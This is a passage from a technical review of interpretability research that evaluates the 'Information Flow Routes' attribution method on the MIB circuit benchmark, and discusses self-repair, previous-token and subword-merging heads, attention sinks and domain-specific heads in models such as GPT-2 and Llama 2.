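The same thing can happen deeper in the model. The query, key and value matrices of a head in GPT-2 Small together read at most 192 of the stream's 768 directions. A vector in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 576, can make up most of the head's input and still affect the head only through normalisation.

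Contribution could still be a good guide in practice if components mostly write in directions that something later reads. Finding out requires interventions.

### A benchmark for methods that find circuits

The main test comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One part of it compares methods for finding circuits, including information flow routes, which they classify as non-causal. It uses four tasks, each with a fixed altered prompt for every original:

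- **Indirect objects:** sentences like the running prompt. The altered prompt replaces the repeated name with a third one.
- **Arithmetic:** sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits. The altered prompt contains different numbers.
- **Colour questions:** multiple-choice questions whose answer is already in the prompt. The altered prompt changes the order or the labels of the options.
- **Science questions:** multiple-choice questions at grade-school level from a dataset called ARC, with an easy and a hard set. The alterations are again to the order or the labels.

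The four models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark doesn't test a model on tasks it does poorly, because there would be little point in looking for a mechanism. GPT-2 Small, for instance, is tested only on the indirect-object task.

Each method has to score the edges of the model. From these scores, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, containing at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. For GPT-2 Small, the smallest has about 32 edges. They then run the model with the circuit's edges intact and every other edge carrying its activation from the altered prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

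$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. A circuit that restores none of the lead scores 0, and one that restores exactly the full model's lead scores 1.

Two measures summarise faithfulness over all sizes, where $k$ is the fraction of edges in the circuit:

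$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how much of the full model's performance the circuits retain, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out components that favour the wrong answer, such as GPT-2's negative name movers, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

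Even a useless method scores better than the worst possible value, because faithfulness must reach 1 at 100%, where the circuit is the whole model. If the method's circuits restore nothing at any size up to 50%, a straight line between the faithfulness values at 50% and 100% gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits score close to these values.

### The scores

The table compares the routes with random circuits and with EAP-IG-inputs, which did best on average among the methods in the original benchmark. EAP-IG-inputs is Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's form of edge attribution patching, which uses averaged slopes.

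| Task and model | CMD: routes | CMD: random | CMD: EAP-IG-inputs | CPR: routes | CPR: random | CPR: EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.85 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1.63 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 3.20 |
| Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
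| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.16 |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| Colour questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| Easy science, Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
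| Hard science, Llama 3.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The routes have an average CMD of 0.61, compared with 0.72 for random circuits and 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the routes are significantly better than random in most cases. This is true but generous, since the routes beat random circuits in eight of the eleven rows, but by 0.06 or less in three of those eight. They do clearly better on arithmetic (where the scores for addition and subtraction are similar), with GPT-2 on indirect objects, and with Llama 3.1 on the colour questions.

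The routes do worst on the indirect-object task, which Ferrando and Voita used to introduce them. As the model gets larger, their CMD on this task rises from 0.42 to 0.83, while that of EAP-IG-inputs stays below 0.05. For Llama 3.1, their CPR is 0.09, well below the 0.25 of a method that restores nothing. A CPR this low is possible only if faithfulness is negative at some circuit sizes, where keeping the selected edges gave the right answer a smaller lead than replacing every edge did.

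CPR adds little to what CMD shows about the routes. If no circuit does better than the full model, the two measures must add up to 1, and for the routes they do in nine of the eleven rows. The sum for arithmetic is 1.11, which indicates that some circuits did better than the full model. The sum for Llama 3.1 on indirect objects is 0.92. The definitions don't allow a sum below 1 for a single set of circuits, so one of the two numbers may be a mistake. On the benchmark's private test set, the measures for the same model and task are 0.89 and 0.11, which add up to 1.

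The CPR of EAP-IG-inputs often exceeds 1 because the method gives each edge a positive or negative score, so one can select only the edges that help the right answer. Information flow routes select edges by proximity, which is never negative and doesn't depend on the answer, so they can't filter out edges that work against the right answer.

The row for hard science questions is less reliable than the others. On the private test set, the routes' CMD on these questions drops from 0.76 to 0.53, and the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs drops from 0.98 to 0.31.

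### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness is an indirect measure because nobody knows the true circuit of a model like Llama 3.1. So Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit chosen in advance. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

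| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations, a slower gradient method | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

Here the routes match EAP-IG-inputs and do far better than exact patching, which measures every edge's effect directly. This is the routes' best result in the benchmark, but there are reasons not to rely on it.

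First, the result for exact patching is strange. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, so it put edges in the wrong order fairly consistently. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered because it is slow and they had to run it on fewer examples, but that should push the score towards 0.5, not far below it. They also point out that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Whatever the cause, a test in which direct measurement does worse than guessing is weak evidence that the routes are better than patching.

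Second, contribution and effect are less likely to differ in such a small model. Its stream has 64 coordinates, and each head reads up to 48 directions through three matrices of 16 columns. That is up to three quarters of the stream, compared with one quarter in GPT-2 Small, so a large vector is much more likely to change what some head does.

### What the benchmark changed about the method

The benchmark requires scores for edges between components, but the routes connect representations of tokens. Mueller and colleagues therefore applied the importance formula to a different graph. They scored the output vector of an earlier component by comparing it with the sum that forms the whole input of a later one.

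In the token graph, everything already in the stream enters a node as a single vector along the residual edge, while the component graph gives each earlier output its own edge. The last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small therefore receives 156 vectors in the component graph (the embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 11 feed-forward blocks), whereas the node above it in the token graph receives two. Dividing a sum more finely changes the scores, as it does when an attention block is split into heads.

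The component graph also doesn't distinguish between heads in the same layer. All 12 heads of a layer in GPT-2 Small read the same stream, so the sum is the same for all of them, and an earlier component's edge to each one gets the same score. An S-inhibition head's edge to a name mover therefore scores no higher than its edges to the other heads in the name mover's layer. Ferrando and Voita's score for a sub-edge does distinguish what each head moved, because it includes the head's attention weight and value matrix. Gradient methods also distinguish the edges, because the gradient at each head's input is different.

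Finally, the scores entering each component add up to 1, which makes them unsuitable for ranking all edges together. A head in the first layer has only one incoming edge, from the embedding, so that edge always scores 1.00. An edge into the last block shares the total with 155 others and might score 0.05 even if it is the strongest. Picking the highest scores overall would fill a small circuit with edges from the embedding to the first layer, with nothing connecting them to the output.

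Mueller and colleagues avoided this by growing the circuit greedily from the output, much like the fixed-size search of Kervadec and colleagues. This guarantees a connection to the output, but it still compares scores from different components. For example, as soon as the search reaches a first-layer head, it adds that head's edge from the embedding before any edge elsewhere that scores below 1.00. Information flow routes were the only method that needed greedy growth to perform well.

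### Does the result apply to the original routes?

Some of the routes' poor performance probably comes from the adaptation. The benchmark also requires one circuit per task, whereas Ferrando and Voita build a graph for every prompt and keep the token positions separate. Per-prompt graphs could include the right edges for each prompt even if no single circuit works well for all prompts. However, the gradient methods also have to produce a single circuit per task, and their circuits are close to the full model on most tasks.

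The benchmark scores also depend very little on small graphs, which are the ones people look at. Half of each score comes from graphs with 50% to 100% of the edges, and about 1% comes from graphs with up to 1% of the edges. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weighting can reverse a comparison. One set of circuits for a Qwen3 model restored the behaviour from the smallest sizes onwards, while another restored nothing until about 1% of the edges and then overshot. The second set scores better on both CPR and CMD, but the first scores better, by 0.76 to 0.59, on a measure that spaces the sizes logarithmically. Nobody seems to have published such a score for the routes, so they could be better or worse at small sizes than the table suggests.

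Another objection is that the benchmark favours methods built on altered prompts, because it tests every circuit by inserting activations from altered prompts. Leaving out a component that does the same thing in both prompts barely changes the score, since its replacement activation is nearly identical to the original. The routes include such generic components by design, and each one counts toward the limit on edges without improving the score.

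Edge attribution patching can replace activations with averages over the dataset instead of values from an altered prompt. In the benchmark's own results, using averages raises its CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.29, so matching the search to the test clearly helps. But the version with averages still has a mean CMD of 0.19 over the eleven rows, compared with 0.61 for the routes. For Llama 3.1 on indirect objects, the figures are 0.04 and 0.83. Altered prompts therefore explain only part of the gap. The rest probably has more to do with the gradient, which measures how each edge affects the right answer's lead, and with the adaptation.

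Outside the benchmark, Kervadec and colleagues also found that the original importance score is a poor guide to which edges preserve the output, and they used neither altered prompts nor a component graph. So the benchmark's exact scores may not transfer to the original routes, but the general finding that the importance score is a weak predictor of causal effect probably does.

### The argument from self-repair

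In reply to tests of this kind, Ferrando and Voita argue that self-repair can't affect their method because it makes no interventions. Self-repair occurs when later components compensate for a removed one, which can make the removed component look unimportant.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example of this problem from GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. They replaced the outputs of the name movers with values from an altered prompt, and did the same separately for the backup name movers. The effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. Judging by these numbers, the backups would seem to be mainly responsible for the output.

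They compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so whether it breaks doesn't depend on her throw, even though her throw broke it. Attribution is designed to identify what caused the outcome in the actual run, which here is Suzy's throw. The name movers did copy the name, and a score based on what they wrote could reflect that. But Ferrando and Voita do not compare the importance of the name movers with that of their backups, so it is unclear whether the routes get even this case right.

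A more basic problem with the argument is that any score computed without interventions is unaffected by self-repair, even a useless one. This includes random scores, which do about as well as the routes on several of the benchmark's tasks. Avoiding this source of error therefore doesn't show that importance is informative, which would require evidence that it predicts something.

Self-repair also can't explain the routes' results in the benchmark. The test replaces all activations outside the circuit at once with those from the altered prompt, so a backup there can't compensate for a missing name mover. A backup inside the circuit could, but that would improve the circuit's score.

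For some purposes, a measure of a head's effect should include compensation. An engineer who wants to know whether disabling a head will stop a model from doing something needs to know whether another head will take over. Even an accurate measurement of the head's contribution in the original run would not reveal this.

Interventions can also take self-repair into account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated their measurement while holding some of the later components at their original values, so that those components could not react. In the rock example, this corresponds to holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock misses. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' was 0.60, so the expected order returned.

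Their method for finding circuits, JuntaLearner, mainly uses another solution, which is to replace whole sets of heads together, starting with large sets and gradually making them smaller. If a name mover and its backup are in the same set, neither can compensate for the loss of the other. On Llama 3.1, this took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. Holding later heads fixed was less useful for finding circuits than the GPT-2 example suggests. Fixing all of them made the circuits worse for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. For Qwen3, it made them more specific to the task but worse in other respects.

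### Later entries in the benchmark

A workshop ran a competition on the benchmark in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. None of the entries in their results builds on the routes, although one team tried. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, considered including the routes in a combination of several methods' scores. The routes' scores are normalised at each node, so they had to normalise the other methods' scores in the same way to make them comparable. The results were clearly weaker than those of EAP-IG-inputs, so they left the routes out. Their final combination of four other methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG-inputs on the same private test set.

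Methods that use interventions can also work well on one model and poorly on another. An entry that replaces the effect of entire paths from input to output had a CMD of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

The top method on the leaderboard in 2026 learns its ranking by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, repeatedly choose a circuit size at random, replace everything outside the current best circuit of that size, and adjust the ranking to preserve the right answer. The method's average CPR is 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At 5.6, the circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer several times over. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because it has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits.

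Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated the circuits released with this method on twelve combinations of task and model. The circuits' average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. By that measure, the leading method's released circuits are further from the model's behaviour than random circuits usually are. The two measures can therefore give opposite results for the same method, but the routes score far worse than the gradient methods on both.

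Causal effect also has more than one meaning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish three questions about a circuit: whether it can produce the behaviour by itself, whether removing it destroys the behaviour, and whether removing it leaves other tasks unharmed. In 15 combinations of task and model, Arora and colleagues' method did better on the first question in eight cases, while JuntaLearner did better on the second in twelve and on the third in thirteen. The benchmark's official measures cover only the first question, so there is no comparable evidence on whether removing the routes would disable a task.

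### Other comparisons of contribution and effect

Several 2026 studies measured both the contribution and the causal effect of the same components. None of them used the importance score from Information Flow Routes for this comparison, but together they suggest when contribution is likely to be a poor guide to causal effect.

The clearest mismatch comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying them, includes an experiment on a 32-layer model with 64 attention and feed-forward blocks. The experiment compares the size of each block's direct contribution to the final score with the effect of patching that block. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they ranked the blocks identically, was 0.08 for an example about safety and −0.28 for one about helpfulness. The late feed-forward blocks contributed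 most but had almost no effect when patched, while early blocks with unremarkable contributions had the largest effects.

Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little. But the pattern makes sense, because a direct contribution includes only what a block adds to the final representation, while patching an early block also changes everything that later blocks compute from it. The routes are traced backwards through the layers, so they could include important early blocks that the direct measure misses. But unlike the direct measure, they don't take into account which direction the final score depends on.

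Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a different architecture, in which each block receives a weighted mix of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. The model computes these weights itself, so one can read off how much comes from where. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell:

| Source and receiving block | Average weight | Fall in log-probability |
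|---|---|---|
| Current state, feed-forward | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Embedding, feed-forward | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older layers, attention | 0.37 | 1.89 |
| Current state, attention | 0.34 | 2.44 |
| Previous group of layers, attention | 0.10 | 0.02 |

For the feed-forward blocks, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current state but about five times the effect. The study covers one small model on an artificial lookup task, and its weights are not distances, so this is only an analogy. Still, it shows that the weights a model assigns to its sources of information can be a poor guide to which information matters.

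Contribution can also predict effects well. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) developed UNPACK, a tracing method that, like the routes, needs one forward pass and no interventions. It scores the connection between two components by how strongly the earlier one's output moves the later one's attention scores or neuron inputs. They then removed components' outputs from what later blocks read and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and damage within each layer averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for those to feed-forward blocks.

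These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked five components per layer with widely spread scores, which are easier to rank correctly. They still suggest that the difficulty comes more from what a score measures than from avoiding interventions. UNPACK passes each vector through the weights of the component that reads it, so anything written in directions that component doesn't read adds nothing to the score. In the example at the start of this section, a score of this kind would give no credit to (30, 0) and full credit to (0, 1). The importance score compares vectors in the residual stream without using the reading component's weights.

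Even UNPACK does not separate components that matter for a task from those that always contribute. On indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 Small, it gave first-layer components high credit whether or not a name was repeated. Without the repetition, components of the known circuit in the next several layers appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues think the first-layer components act like a constant that the model adds to every prompt.

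Chen and colleagues needed matched prompts without the repetition to see this difference. Tracing from a single run was supposed to make this kind of contrastive template unnecessary. They had no suitable contrast for the year-completion task, so they could not make the same check there.

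## Which attention heads matter for almost every kind of text?

Components that contribute to every prediction make it harder to see which ones matter for a particular task, so Ferrando and Voita subtracted them from their results for the indirect-object sentences. They then studied such components separately, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages.

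Information Flow Routes records how much each head and each feed-forward block contributed to every token's residual stream. A head's score at a token is the sum of the importances of its sub-edges from all source positions. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads and 32 feed-forward blocks, so every token gets 1,056 scores. These scores come from the full graph, before any tracing, so a head can score highly at a token even if nothing it wrote there affected a later prediction.

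Information Flow Routes also compares heads by activation frequency, here the share of tokens at which a head has a sub-edge scoring above τ = 0.01. This measure favours heads that read from a single position. Suppose one head has a sub-edge from the previous token with an importance of 0.03, while another has sub-edges from ten tokens with an importance of 0.003 each. Both heads have a total importance of 0.03, but only the first counts as active.

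### Heads that read the previous token

Ferrando and Voita call a head a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence comes from the token just before the current one. They measure influence by contribution. The idea comes from machine translation research, which identified such heads by their attention weights instead.

Llama 2-7B has several previous-token heads, and almost all of them are by far the most active heads in their layers. A head could take most of its influence from the previous token and still write almost nothing, so this result doesn't follow from the definition of a previous-token head. But activation frequency favours heads that read from one place, so it probably exaggerates how much more active these heads are than the others.

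Previous-token heads also exist in other models. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in 100 passages from four novels. With tokens that attract attention regardless of the text excluded, the previous token received 8.1% of the attention and was the top target of 214 heads. Few heads attended almost entirely to one kind of target, and the median head gave its top kind only 23% of its attention. In three smaller models, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found exactly one head per model that attended extremely strongly to the previous token. Of the 30 heads that its method ranked highest in each model, between 9 and 14 were previous-token heads.

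These heads seem to prepare information for other heads more than they predict words directly. When Oskin turned attention to the previous token into a rule for guessing the next one, the rule improved agreement with the model by at most 0.08 percentage points. Judging by the model's weights, 167 of 248 heads that read from distant text get their strongest input from heads in the first two layers. Those early heads give the previous token 49% of their attention on average, compared with 1.8% for heads in general.

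*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides causal evidence from a test in which Gemma-2 9B was given worked sums whose answers were all one too high. The model normally follows the pattern and adds one to the next answer. Disabling its previous-token heads made it return almost completely to ordinary arithmetic. The heads matter for this task, but the task depends on copying a pattern from the prompt, which is where one would expect them to matter most.

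To test whether these heads matter in general, one could disable them on ordinary text and compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. Neither Ferrando and Voita nor Oskin did this.

### Heads that join the pieces of a word

When a word arrives in several pieces, the model has to work out which word they form. Ferrando and Voita looked for heads that help with this, which they call subword-merging heads. Such a head must not be a previous-token head, and it must meet two conditions:

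- In at least 70% of cases, a later piece of a word gets more than half of the head's influence from earlier pieces of the same word.
- In at least 70% of cases, the head's total influence on the first piece of a word is no more than 0.005%.

The second limit is very strict, since 0.005% is 200 times smaller than the threshold of 0.01. For example, suppose the word "anticipation" arrives as "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion". The two types of head would then typically read from these places:

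| Current piece | Previous-token head | Subword-merging head |
|---|---|---|
| "ant" | the word before | almost nothing |
| "ic" | "ant" | "ant" |
| "ipa" | "ic" | "ant", "ic" or both |
| "tion" | "ipa" | any of the three earlier pieces |

The two types look the same at the second piece and differ most clearly at the first, where a merging head has nothing to merge.

In Llama 2-7B, the merging heads are among the most active heads in the lower layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found similar heads by comparing 16-token inputs that ended in a four-token word with inputs that did not. These heads are in early layers and contribute only to building such words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of this merging in a model's weights, without running the model.

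Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran the best causal test, also on Llama 2-7B, in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took words that the tokenizer stores whole, such as "poor", fed them to the model in two pieces, and checked whether the model ended up with the same representation as for the whole word. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" worked well, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 near the top of the model. Splitting "error" into "err" and "or" worked badly, with a similarity of 0.48.

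Both splits end in "or", so any difference at that token must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter took the output of one attention block at "or" from the successful run and inserted it into the failed one. If that output carries information about the first piece, the model should now build "poor" instead of "error". Over 6,409 pairs, the attention block in the second layer closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, more than any other component. Three of its 32 heads together closed 39% of the gap.

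When they did the same with ordinary phrases that end in the same word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the block closed only 6%, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. This fits the definition of a merging head, which should do little at the start of a new word.

Attention only brings the earlier piece to the later one, and the feed-forward block then combines them into a word. For pairs of words with the same first piece and different second pieces, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", inserting the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while inserting the feed-forward block's output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models that encode positions by rotating vectors, as Llama 2 does, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

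This is good evidence that merging heads do what the routes suggest, and that they aren't peculiar to Llama 2. It doesn't show that the two papers found the same heads, because in a two-piece word a previous-token head could deliver the first piece just as well. In longer words, the middle pieces also pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle pieces of five-piece words, the similarity to the whole word fell by up to 21%. A chain of previous-token heads could pass along some of this information over several layers, which the definition of a merging head wouldn't cover. The tests also exclude words that the tokenizer can't store whole, such as rare names, for which merging presumably matters most.

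### Patterns by part of speech

The 1,056 numbers can also show whether the model processes similar tokens in similar ways. Ferrando and Voita plotted them with t-SNE, which places tokens with similar numbers close together on a plane, and coloured the points by part of speech.

Function words, such as determiners and prepositions, formed clusters by part of speech. Content words mostly shared one large cluster, although verbs lay somewhat apart from nouns. First pieces of words were clearly separated from later ones, as one would expect if some heads are active only at later pieces. For the same reason, numbers formed two clusters, first digits and later digits.

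The groups were less clear when the colours showed the part of speech of the next word. Ferrando and Voita conclude that the pattern of importance depends more on the token the model is reading than on the one it will predict. They suggest that the lower layers process inputs in a generic way, while the upper layers depend on finer distinctions. But they used the word that actually came next in the text, which is often not the word the model predicted. This adds noise to the next-word side of the comparison.

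Points close together in a t-SNE plot probably have similar numbers, but the plot is poor evidence about the larger layout. The sizes of clusters and the distances between them depend on the algorithm's settings, and t-SNE can split continuous data into separate clusters. Nouns and adjectives could also appear mixed in one cluster and still differ consistently in a few of the 1,056 numbers.

Ferrando and Voita say that one can infer the part of speech of function words rather accurately from the importances, but they report no accuracy. Training a classifier on the original numbers would measure it, as long as the test used words that did not appear in training. New words are needed because English has few determiners and "the" is by far the most common, so a cluster of determiners may consist largely of the word "the".

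### Activity by depth

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Llama 2-7B are most active in the lower layers and become less active towards the top. The exception is the last feed-forward block, which has very high importance. Ferrando and Voita take this to mean that the block substantially changes the representation just before the model converts it into a prediction.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar pattern in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Part of the drop is expected because the stream gets longer as outputs accumulate.

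A layer with a smaller share can still be important. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time on mathematical questions. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on predictions at later tokens, but the late layers mattered as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current token. They seem to refine the model's choice of the next word in small steps, and an importance score based on size understates such steps. The routes show more activity in the lower layers than in the upper ones, which reflects how much each layer changes the stream but is a much weaker guide to how much the answer depends on it.

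### The first period of a text

One cluster in the t-SNE plot lies apart from the others. Of its 826 points, 823 are the first period in a text. At these tokens, the residual connection receives nearly all the importance in most layers, so even at τ = 0.01 the graph is almost a straight line.

The period behaves this way even when it doesn't end a sentence, as after "St" in a text that begins "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas". For later tokens, it then plays much the same role as the special token that marks the start of a text. Ferrando and Voita show this for one head in the middle of the model, where tokens after the first period split their attention between that period and the start token.

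Attention sinks are tokens that attract a lot of attention without being informative. According to Oskin, they receive about 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is useful to it, the head can put them on a sink whose value vector is very short and add almost nothing to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when a certain condition holds and otherwise attends to the start token. Subword-merging heads presumably need a similar sink at the first piece of each word.

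The periods in this cluster are the ones where Sun and colleagues had found extremely large values in two coordinates of Llama 2-7B. Ferrando and Voita pointed to concurrent work that attributed these values to an early feed-forward block. Later research has confirmed this and explained how the block singles out these tokens.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain that the first token's representation stands out because that token can attend only to itself. Every later token receives an average over several value vectors, and if a head averages $n$ unrelated vectors with equal weights, the result has only $1/n$ of their variance. In the second layer, the first token's representation strongly activates a few feed-forward neurons with unusually large weights, which write enormous values into a few coordinates. From the next layer on, heads attend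 to the token that carries these values.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues prevented a token at position 10 from attending to anything before it. The token became a new sink. Increasing the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but simply making the output longer did not.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why a period can take the first token's role. At a period, early heads attend mostly to the period itself, whatever comes before it. This leaves the period almost as isolated as the first token, so its representation moves towards the same direction that triggers the feed-forward block. The block's output jumps suddenly because it grows with the square of the input's alignment with that direction. But this account seems to apply to every period, so it doesn't by itself explain why only the first one becomes a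 sink in Llama 2-7B. Oskin found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B, where the vector at the first line break is 712 times as long as the median, while those at later line breaks are ordinary.

Heads and feed-forward blocks score close to zero in the middle layers partly because their contributions are measured against such a long vector. Another reason is that their input is almost the same at every sink token, because normalisation shrinks everything in the stream except the few huge coordinates. A feed-forward block's output at the first period can therefore depend only slightly on the text.

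Near the top of the model, a feed-forward block cancels the huge values by adding their opposites. The importance score is unreliable here because two vectors that cancel can both get a proximity of zero.

### Are sinks the same in other models?

The cause of attention sinks differs between architectures. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that GPT-2's sink depends on the vector that encodes the first position. In the layers they measured, later tokens gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced this to 2%, while removing the first word's embedding changed almost nothing. A constant that GPT-2 adds when computing attention scores also contributes. Llama 2 has strong sinks too, although it has neither this constant nor learned position vectors.

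Huge values aren't necessary either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
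| Gates that can turn down a head's output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The extra normalisation removed most of the excess size but left the sinks in place. The gates, which depend on the current text, removed both. This supports the idea that sinks are a way for heads to do nothing, since they mostly disappeared once the heads had another way to do that. It also suggests that the first-period anomaly would be weaker or absent in a model with such gates.

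Some newer models have additional sinks that form in much later layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 model families and found these sinks in several generations of Qwen models, but not in Llama 3.1. In DeepSeek-14B, some uninformative tokens, including some thousands of tokens into a text, behave normally up to layer 22. A feed-forward block then turns them towards the start token's direction, and they act as sinks for 2 to 22 layers. The routes at such a token would probably look ordinary in the lower half of the model and then shrink to little more than the residual connection, but nobody seems to have traced them.

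## Which heads matter only for certain domains or tasks?

Previous-token and subword-merging heads are active in nearly any text. Other heads in Llama 2-7B contribute almost nothing to ordinary web pages but a lot to computer code or sums. Ferrando and Voita found them by averaging the importance of every head and feed-forward block over 1,000 sentences from each of several sources:

- C4, the web pages from their general experiments
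- FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in about 200 languages, and from which they took English, Russian, Italian and Spanish
- code from the CodeParrot dataset
- short addition and subtraction problems

The heads that mattered most for addition were among the lowest-scoring heads on C4. Code, non-English text and arithmetic each had different important heads. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but several heads were active for only one of the two. Ferrando and Voita suggest that the heads specific to one operation may take part in the calculation itself, while the shared ones respond to arithmetic in general.

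Information Flow Routes found some heads that were important for non-English text as a whole, but none that were important for Russian, Italian or Spanish alone. The paper's tentative explanation is that Llama 2's training data contained too little of each language for the model to develop separate heads.

The importance of feed-forward blocks also varied by domain. The last block was very important on web text but much less so on non-English text. On addition and subtraction, the importance scores of feed-forward blocks fell to zero in some layers, although those blocks may still have had some effect.

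### What an average can hide

A head's average importance over all tokens depends on how often the tokens it acts on appear. Suppose a head has an importance of 0.05 at every digit and zero everywhere else. If digits make up 1% of the tokens in web text and 60% of those in arithmetic problems, the head's average importance is 0.0005 in web text and 0.03 in arithmetic problems. It would look like an addition head, although it does the same thing to any number, including dates and phone numbers.

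A fairer comparison for addition would be text full of numbers that doesn't involve adding them. Subtraction partly provides this, since both kinds of problem consist mostly of digits. Heads whose importance differs between addition and subtraction are therefore better evidence of specialisation than heads whose importance differs between arithmetic and web text. However, the two operations also give answers of different sizes, and a head could respond to that.

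A subword-merging head could similarly be mistaken for a non-English head just because tokenizers built mainly on English usually split words in other languages into more pieces. The head would then have more pieces to merge in Russian than in English. Llama 2's merging heads are in the lower layers, so this explanation is less likely for non-English heads in higher layers.

### What the specialised heads write

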